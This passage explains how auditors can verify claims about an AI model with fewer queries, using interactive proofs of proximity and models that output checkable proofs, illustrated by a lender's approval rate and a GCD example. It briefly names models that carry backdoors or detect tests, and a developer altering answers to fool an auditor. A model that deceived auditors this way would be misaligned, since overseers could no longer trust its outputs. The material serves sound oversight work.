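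Auditors can also reduce the number of queries by getting help from someone they don't trust. In an interactive proof of proximity, a prover who knows the whole function tries to convince a verifier that the function obeys a rule. The verifier can question the prover and query the function. An honest prover convinces the verifier with high probability if the function obeys the rule, but any prover has only a small probability of doing so if the function is ε-far from obeying it.

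In the simplest version, the developer sends the auditor a single message. Without it, finding a contradiction in the earlier example of two million odd-or-even questions about a million events can take about 46,000 answers. If the developer claims that the answers are consistent, the auditor can ask for the list of which events happen. If 11% of the answers would have to change to become consistent, at least 11% of them disagree with any such list. The auditor then needs to check only 26 random answers against the list for a 95% chance of finding a disagreement.

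A conversation can replace such a long list. Suppose a lender says that its model approves exactly half of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible applications. The auditor asks the lender to divide the applications into two equal groups by a fixed rule and state the number of approvals in each. The two numbers must add up to the stated total. The auditor picks one group at random, asks the lender to divide it in the same way, and continues until one application remains. The auditor then queries the model on it.

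If the stated total is wrong by some amount, the numbers for the two halves must be wrong by at least that amount in total. The error per application therefore doesn't shrink, on average, as the groups get smaller. If the model approves 49% of applications instead of the stated 50%, the last query contradicts the lender with probability at least 1%. About 300 such conversations, with one query each, are enough to detect the false total with 95% probability. Without the lender's help, distinguishing an approval rate of 49% or 51% from exactly 50% takes about 32,500 random queries, with a 5% chance of error either way.

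For some properties that are extremely hard to test, asking the prover one question and receiving one reply can reduce the verifier's work to a power of the logarithm of the work testing requires. A prover can sometimes help even if the party querying the function and the party questioning the prover share only random choices made in advance. In this setting, one question and one reply can add little to ordinary testing, but three messages can make verification far more efficient for some properties.

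All these proofs assume that the function stays fixed. If the lender can change the model's answer to the final query, it can make any false total look right. The auditor therefore needs a copy of the model, or some other way to stop the lender from altering answers during the conversation.

A model can also output a proof with each answer. Suppose it outputs 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, along with the equation 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. Both numbers are multiples of 21, and the equation shows that any number dividing both must also divide 21, so the answer is right. In 2024 Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained small transformers to produce such proofs. The proofs were valid for most inputs, and for nearly all when the training examples included the intermediate steps of the calculation.

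A user who accepts only answers with valid proofs is protected from wrong answers, even if the model has a backdoor, stores earlier questions or detects tests. At worst, the model fails to supply a proof. This protection covers only questions whose answers have proofs the user can check, which excludes most forecasts and legal judgements.
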